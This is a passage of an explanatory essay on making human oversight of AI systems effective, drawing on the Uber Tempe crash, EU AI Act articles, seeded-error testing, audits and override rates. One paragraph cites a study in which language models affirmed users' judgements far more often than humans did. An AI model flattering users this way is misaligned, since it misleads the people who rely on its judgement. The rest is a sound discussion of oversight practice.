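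Uber's earlier decisions should be treated the same way. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the operators, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving 1.4 seconds for the operator to look up and brake. Even if she hadn't reacted, the automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the others.

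The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor risk management, including its weak supervision of operators, contributed to the crash. Afterward, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's safety systems on and stopped holding back emergency braking.

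### What the AI Act covers and omits

The AI Act covers much of what the four conditions require. The table compares them with Article 14(4), which lists what the system must enable overseers to do, and with Article 26(2), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The gaps in the last column are based partly on the analysis by Sterz and colleagues.

| Condition | Article 14(4) | Article 26(2) | Not specified |
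|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overriding outputs and stopping the system | Authority | How much time the reviewer must have |
| Epistemic access | Understanding the system's limits, monitoring it and interpreting its output | Competence and training | Understanding the system's inputs |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias | "Necessary support" | Workload, fatigue and monotony |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent | Targets, penalties and conflicting duties |

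The correspondence is rough, because Sterz and colleagues also connect the power to override with self-control, and automation bias with both knowledge and intentions. They call Article 14(4) a loose collection that lists a very concrete stop button next to a vague demand for understanding. They also find it odd that the list singles out automation bias, when exhaustion, lack of motivation and many other biases matter too.

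The lack of attention to inputs could matter in practice. In the recorded job interview example, a reviewer could interpret a low score correctly and still not know that a bad microphone caused it.

The law barely covers intentions because it regulates conduct rather than motives. Sterz and colleagues point out that the Act's large fines give organisations a strong reason to comply, but the fines don't remove a bonus that rewards staff for approving outputs quickly. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the Act sets no minimum number of reviewers or time per case. A deployer could meet the explicit requirements on training and authority and still give a reviewer 15 seconds for a decision that takes six minutes. Regulators and courts would then have to decide whether this counts as effective oversight or "necessary support".

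### Three aims of oversight

What a reviewer needs also depends on which of Gaube and colleagues' three aims the deployer has chosen.

In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, Unica might score applicants from institutions that aren't in the official ranking, because the software can't score them. She needs to know about each case in time and be able to do the work herself, but she doesn't have to find errors in scores that look normal. A monitor can support handovers by checking for inputs outside the operating domain. In Tempe, Uber's design relied on a handover in an emergency, but the system didn't alert the operator when the emergency began.

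To detect errors, the reviewer must recognise bad outputs that the system produces with apparent confidence, such as Alexa's score, and decide whether to override them. She can do this only if the errors leave some sign that a person can find. The monitor helps by showing her where to look, but she also needs to know the subject well enough to tell a real problem from a false alarm.

The third aim is synergy, in which the person and the AI perform better together than either would alone. Unica would have to correct the system's bad scores and leave its good ones unchanged, even when she disagrees with them, so her own mistakes now count as a risk too.

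A deployer should decide what human oversight is meant to achieve before it designs the monitor or chooses the reviewers. It need not abandon handovers because of evidence that people and AI rarely make better decisions together than either could alone. But it can't advertise such an improvement if its reviewers only take over when the software fails.

### Help from other people

The conditions so far concern one reviewer and one system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight is better understood through relations between people. On this view, professional expertise develops and survives through work with others rather than being an individual's fixed possession. Oversight therefore depends on how the system's users get on with one another, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect.

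AI can weaken these relations. A doctor who receives a precise-looking risk score may no longer ask a colleague for a second opinion. Chatbots may also make people less used to criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so.

Banks makes a theoretical argument and does not test whether stronger relations reduce harm. The argument is also compatible with the four conditions, since a reviewer often meets them with other people's help. A colleague may know why Alexa's institution has a poor reputation, a developer can explain why the ranking has so much weight, and Alexa herself may be able to point out a mistake in her file. A second operator in the Uber car could have watched the road and reminded the first to do so.

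Adding people doesn't always help, though. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would be clearly responsible. So a deployer has to decide who acts on which flags and who takes over when that person is away.

### How much is enough?

Sterz and colleagues use the words "sufficient" and "fitting" in their definition but don't state how much knowledge or power is sufficient. A court deciding whether Unica's university met Article 14 could agree with all four conditions and still not know whether six minutes per flag was enough.

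Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is intentional. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and different settings need different levels, so calling someone effective means she is effective enough for her task. They think the question of how much is enough is important but outside the scope of their paper.

This is a good reason not to set one threshold for every system, but much of the practical work remains. It also makes the definition partly circular. They consider a reviewer's knowledge sufficient if it allows her to achieve her objectives, so we may have to see whether she catches errors before we can tell whether she knew enough. The conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for certifying that it works. Time is an exception, because a negative time budget shows without a test that an arrangement will fail.

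### Blame without control

Another danger is that a human operator can take the blame for a failure and so protect the organisation or the designers who caused it. Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Gaube and colleagues cite this work when they warn that overseers can become scapegoats.

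A reviewer can easily be blamed for a harm because her name is in the log. If she approved 400 outputs in a day and one of them harmed someone, the log shows that she approved it, but it may not show that she had only one minute for each output or that the monitor had given her no reason to look closer.

By Sterz and colleagues' account, the reviewer was not morally responsible if she lacked causal power, epistemic access or self-control. The blame then belongs to whoever knew about her situation and could have changed it. But Sterz and colleagues caution that their definition isn't a model for legal responsibility, which differs between countries and areas of law, so this defence may not protect her job or keep her out of court.

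Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where their responsibility ends. They also argue that a choice that makes no real difference should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight. A deployer could support this by recording each decision and the conditions under which it was made, such as the time available, the information on the screen and the number of cases waiting. The record would also help identify a reviewer who had everything she needed and didn't use it.

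### When the conditions cannot be met

Sometimes a deployer can restore the conditions by changing how it uses the system. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 miles per hour. In Tempe, Herzberg would have come into an attentive driver's normal view when the car was 243 feet from the point of impact. At 25 miles per hour, the operator would have had about six seconds to start braking, compared with 2.8 seconds at the actual speed. A bank could use its scoring system only for small loans, or a hospital could restrict a diagnostic tool to patients whose scans its radiologists have time to check.

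If no person can react in time, an automatic safeguard has to act first. People can still choose its limits in advance and revise them later. Gaube and colleagues expect real-time oversight to be infeasible for some systems of many interacting AI agents, which may need guardrails before deployment.

In the drone experiment, participants chose more accurately only when the software left them a single option. They then contributed little beyond a click and felt least responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should demand human oversight at all when a safer design leaves people no meaningful choice. But their software never removed the right answer in the first nine rounds, and a real system sometimes would. If a deployer has good evidence that the automated process is safer, it is more honest to take responsibility for that process than to hire someone just to approve its choices.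 The AI Act may not permit this for high-risk systems, since it requires that people be able to oversee them effectively.

If neither a different use nor an automatic safeguard makes the risk acceptable, the deployer shouldn't use the system for that decision. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a high-risk system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, even when used according to its instructions.

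An arrangement that meets all four conditions at first may later stop meeting them. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the task and can lose the expertise they need to oversee it. A radiologist who reads only flagged scans for five years will see few ordinary ones. If the hospital wants her to be able to take over when the system fails, it has to keep giving her scans to read without the system's help.

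## Testing and correcting the whole arrangement over time

A hospital or an employer can have a good monitor and well-trained reviewers and still not know whether fewer errors reach the people affected. To find out, it has to test the monitor and the reviewers together, and repeat the test because the system, the cases and the reviewers all change.

### The combined effect on errors

In the example with 10,000 outputs a day, 200 outputs are wrong, and the monitor flags 160 of them along with 980 acceptable ones. If reviewers correct a share h of the flagged errors and wrongly change a share f of the false alarms, the number of errors at the end of the day is

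200 − 160h + 980f

Suppose a strong team corrects 70% of the flagged errors and wrongly changes 3% of the false alarms. It removes 112 errors and adds about 29, leaving about 117. A weak team that corrects 40% and wrongly changes 8% removes 64 errors and adds about 78, leaving about 214, which is more than there would be without any review.

Review lowers the number of errors only if reviewers are more than 980/160, or about 6.1, times as likely to change a flagged error as a false alarm. The ratio is 23 for the strong team and 5 for the weak one. (The weak team could still be worth having if a wrongly changed output does much less harm than an uncorrected error.)

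The best threshold for the monitor also depends on the team. The table shows the errors that remain at the three thresholds from the earlier example, assuming each team's rates stay the same.

| Threshold | Monitor's sensitivity | Errors left by the strong team | Errors left by the weak team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 155 | 359 |
| Middle | 80% | 117 | 214 |
| Strict | 50% | 139 | 184 |

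A deployer that chose the threshold with the highest sensitivity would get the worst result with either team. The weak team does some good only at the strict threshold, where it sees few false alarms. In practice the rates would also shift, because people respond differently when more of the flags are real.

### Planting known errors

To estimate h and f, a deployer needs cases for which it knows the right answer. It can create them by placing known bad cases, called seeded errors, among the real ones.

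For more than twenty years, airports have tested baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the object, the software shows that it was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without it. The software also alerts screeners when they miss one. Supervisors get a detection rate for real shifts, and screeners get practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

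The result of a test depends on where the deployer inserts the errors. If it feeds 100 wrong outputs to the monitor, the monitor might flag 80 and the reviewers might correct 56 of those, so the whole arrangement corrects 56%. If it puts the errors straight into the reviewers' queue, it learns that the reviewers correct 70% but learns nothing about the monitor. The deployer also has to include outputs it knows to be acceptable, because otherwise a team that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

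AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a similar "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide to human oversight. In one of its examples, the software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA says this mode should run only in test environments, because an error planted in live use could lead to a real error.

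Reviewers can do better on a test than in their normal work, because they know they are being tested and errors are usually more common in the test. In a mammogram study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed far more cancers during normal work than in a special test session. Planting errors in live work gives a more realistic measure of how many errors reviewers catch, but a deployer should do this only if it can reliably remove each planted case before anyone acts on it. A university, for example, could plant an invented applicant, as long as that applicant never takes a real person's place on the shortlist.

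Small tests also measure individual reviewers imprecisely. If someone corrects 14 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true correction rate runs from about 46% to 88%. With 140 out of 200, it runs from about 63% to 76%. If an employer ranked its staff after 20 cases each, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

Seeded errors also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought of. Reviewers may become very good at spotting those kinds, or learn to recognise the seeded examples themselves, and still miss a new kind of error.

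### Checking real cases

Audit samples can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. An auditor draws real outputs at random and works out the right answer for each, ideally without knowing what the monitor or the reviewer decided. Samples of unflagged outputs show how much the monitor misses, within the statistical limits described earlier. They don't show how well the reviewers perform, so the auditor also needs to sample flagged outputs, both those the reviewers changed and those they left alone.

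| Source of the remaining errors | Strong team | Weak team |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the monitor missed | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged errors the reviewers left unchanged | 48 | 96 |
| Acceptable outputs the reviewers made wrong | 29 | 78 |
| Total | 117 | 214 |

An audit of unflagged outputs alone would find the same 40 errors a day with both teams. The breakdown also helps the deployer choose a remedy. A better monitor could remove at most 40 of the weak team's 214 errors unless it also raised fewer false alarms. Clearer rules about when to change an output, however, might prevent many of the 78 new errors.

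Auditors may need data on ethnicity or health to see whether errors fall more heavily on one group, but deployers are not normally allowed to use such data. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets deployers of high-risk systems process it in exceptional cases, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

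### Comparing review with no review

The most direct test is to send a random half of the outputs through monitoring and review and let the other half take effect without either. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the strong team's improvement, from an error rate of 2% to about 1.2%, the deployer would need roughly 3,600 outputs in each group. Experts would have to check all 7,200, which would take about 720 hours at six minutes each.

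An expert can estimate the same net effect on errors with much less work by checking only the outputs that reviewers change, since the rest are the same as they would have been without review. The strong team changes 141 outputs a day. An expert could check these in about 14 hours and would find 112 improvements and 29 new errors. The expert should see both versions of each output without knowing which one came from the reviewer.

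This shortcut misses any effect review has on other people's behaviour. In the hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, emergency clinicians might read scans less carefully because they know a senior radiologist will audit their readings. Only a comparison with clinicians who have no such backup would show whether they do.

Comparing the months before and after review begins is easier to arrange but harder to interpret, because the mix of patients or applicants may also have changed. A deployer with several branches could instead introduce review at one branch at a time, in random order. Leaving real people without review may be unethical or illegal, so for high-risk uses the best time for a comparison is before the system makes any decisions.

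### Why override rates say so little

The override rate is the share of flagged outputs that reviewers change. It is the easiest figure to get because it can be calculated without knowing the right answers. In the example, the strong team changes 141 of the 1,140 flagged outputs and the weak team changes 142, so both have an override rate of about 12%, even though the strong team prevents 83 errors a day and the weak team adds 14.

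A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. The flags may nearly all be false alarms, the reviewers may be approving everything unread, or the override form may be too much trouble to fill in. Seeded errors can help distinguish these cases. If a team with an override rate of 1% corrects 90% of the seeded errors, there was probably little else to correct, but if it corrects only 10%, it isn't checking the outputs.

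The rate is more useful as a warning of change. If it drops from 12% to 4% within a month, someone should find out whether the system has improved or the reviewers have stopped challenging it.

### From one error to all the others like it

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then watch the effect. Someone who finds a problem they can't solve alone passes it to another layer of oversight. In a radiology example, they name the people who could take each step, and they use an invented case to show how the steps connect.

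Suppose a senior radiologist checks a sample of unflagged head scans and finds a bleed that both the AI tool and the emergency clinician missed. She corrects the report and calls the patient's doctors. Although her check comes late, it has the same effect on the patient as real-time oversight.

The next task in the systemic layer is to find out who else is affected. The clinical safety officer discovers that the scan came from a scanner that had received new software three weeks earlier. The log lists 600 scans from that scanner since then, and radiologists reread them all, including the 560 that the monitor didn't flag. They find three more missed bleeds. If the log hadn't recorded which scanner produced each image and which software it was running, the officer would have had to search every scan in the hospital or give up.

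The hospital then has to decide whether to keep using the tool. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, a governance committee limits the AI to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions. Here the hospital could suspend it for one scanner. A full suspension might be worse for patients if it lengthened waits, but someone needs the authority to order one without waiting for the committee's next meeting.

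The hospital also informs the provider, which may learn that twelve other hospitals have the same scanner and the same problem, a pattern no single deployer could see. The compliance layer checks that these reports go out and can force a repair. Gaube and colleagues describe a compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained in response to patient reports.

### Repairing the system and resetting the monitor

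When the provider delivers a new version, the hospital should test it on the four scans with missed bleeds, on other scans from the same machine, and on ordinary scans that the old version read correctly. Catching the four missed bleeds proves little, since the provider may have trained the new version on those scans. The ordinary scans show whether the changes have caused new errors.

When a hospital replaces the network, it also has to recalibrate the monitor before relying on its flags. A box around internal features is based on the old network, and the new network may represent the same scans with quite different numbers. A conformal threshold is also based on the old network's scores. Reviewers may need new training too, because they have learned to look for mistakes that the system no longer makes.

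A successful repair to the AI system can even make the old arrangement harmful. The improved system in the earlier example makes only 20 errors a day. At the middle threshold, the monitor flags 16 of them, along with 998 acceptable outputs. The strong team, working exactly as before, corrects 11 errors and introduces 30. That leaves 39 errors, nearly twice as many as the system made. With this team, none of the three thresholds would bring the total below 20. The deployer would need a more precise monitor, or a rule that reviewers change an output only when they have clear evidence against it.

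### Who must log, monitor and report

Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act divides these tasks between provider and deployer.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the identity of the people who verified a match. It doesn't expressly require an admissions system to record which scores the monitor flagged or what the reviewer did. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed or took and the person's final action, because an expert needs both to check the changed outputs.

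Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, although other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Six months may be enough for a recruitment agent whose mistakes come to light within weeks, but a university that wants to compare scores with students' results will need its logs for years.

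Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and to pass relevant information to the provider. It doesn't clearly require them to use seeded errors or audit samples if the instructions don't mention these.

*Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the purpose is to improve systems and correct them in good time. The analysis should also cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant, which could include a runtime monitor. Providers must write a monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan by February 2026, but the 2026 amendment requires only guidance with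 a template, by 2 September 2027. Publication on that date would leave providers of hiring or credit systems three months to use the template before their duties begin in December 2027.

Serious incidents have stricter rules. They include death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the provider's deadlines for telling the authorities:

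- The general limit is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.
- If someone has died, the limit is 10 days.
- For a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, it is two days.

The provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely link to the system sooner, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause.

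A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as summarized by the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours.

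Under the 2026 amendment, some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly those about systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the hospital's missed bleeds would fall under the medical device reporting rules.

All these deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of an incident. If a deployer never audits unflagged outputs, it may meet every deadline because it never finds anything to report.

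### Checklists and performance tests

An authority can check whether a deployer's oversight is effective by inspecting the paperwork or testing the human overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseers have been told about automation bias, whether they have received suitable training, and whether there is a stop button. This method is inexpensive, and companies already know it from other product rules. But the list could grow indefinitely, for instance with items on the overseers' skills or the longest permitted shift, and a deployer could satisfy every item without preventing any harm.

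In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect errors, step in when necessary and override the right outputs. Researchers can also compare several designs to find the best one. These tests require money and expertise. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it isn't clear whether the deployer has to repeat the test after every update or change of staff.

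Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives no clear result. That seems too lenient, because the weak team in the example could have complete training records, a working stop button and full authority, and its checklist would give a clear result. The level of risk would be a better reason to demand a performance test than gaps in the paperwork.

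Some requirements, such as detecting unfair scores, are hard to test because there is no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since a company can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible. A deployer can guard against this by writing down, before the test, what would count as failure, such as correcting fewer than 60% of the seeded errors or wrongly changing more than 4% of the acceptable outputs.

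AESIA's guide leans towards paperwork, even though it includes forced errors. Nearly all of the 32 documents it lists are manuals, requirements and descriptions of procedures. The list includes a manual for the forced-error function but not the results of using it. The guide does tell deployers to analyse how people respond to the planted errors, so the results should exist.

For high-risk uses, the guide also recommends that a person usually validate every action, even when there are many. Reviewing 10,000 outputs a day at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours a day. If the strong team reviewed everything and still corrected 70% of errors and wrongly changed 3% of correct outputs, it would correct 140 errors and introduce 294, leaving 354 errors in total. People might make fewer wrong changes when no flag has made them suspicious, but a deployer would have to test this before following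 the advice.

### The unfinished European standard

Companies are waiting for prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, to clarify what Article 14 means in practice. Once the EU has adopted it as a harmonised standard, authorities will presume that providers who follow it meet the legal requirements it covers. The standard could therefore determine whether providers have to show how well oversight works or only that it exists.

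Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the standard was still a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and had arranged to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote. By October, they had still not published this one.

The delay doesn't remove the duties in the Act, and Langer and colleagues expect that some small companies without a compliance department may put off using AI because they can't tell what the law requires. A deployer that keeps records of its seeded errors and audits will at least have those to show an authority, whatever the standard ends up requiring.

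### Should the evidence come first?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), objects to allowing risky systems on the condition that a person oversees them. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can provide it effectively, although research suggested that people mostly can't. Green argues that such policies are worse than useless because they make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have had to reject, and when the software does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it.

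Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm in a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply to Green is that the AI Act combines oversight with other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This weakens Green's objection to the law as written, but it doesn't help much if a provider accepts a higher error rate because there is a human reviewer, which is the behaviour Green worries about.

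Another reply is that the evidence doesn't show that people are generally unable to oversee AI. Many experiments tested people without relevant expertise, or gave them advice on every case instead of flags on a few. Oversight can work under the right conditions, for example when people are better at the task than the AI. But if success depends on the conditions, someone has to check whether a particular workplace meets them, which supports Green's remedy.

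The most serious difficulty is that evidence collected before deployment goes out of date. The hospital could not have tested in advance what its scanner's next software update would do, and reviewers who do well in a two-day trial may be careless after a year. Delaying deployment also does harm if the existing process is bad. An overworked admissions office may treat applicants less fairly than a mediocre scoring system would, and every year of further testing leaves another group of applicants with the old process.

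These are good reasons to keep testing after deployment, but they don't justify deploying without evidence. A university could run the scoring system and its monitor for one admissions round while staff decide as before, without seeing the scores. Reviewers could then work through the flagged cases, including some with planted errors, and experts could check every score the reviewers changed. No applicant would be affected, and the university would know before the next round whether its reviewers were more like the strong team or the weak one.
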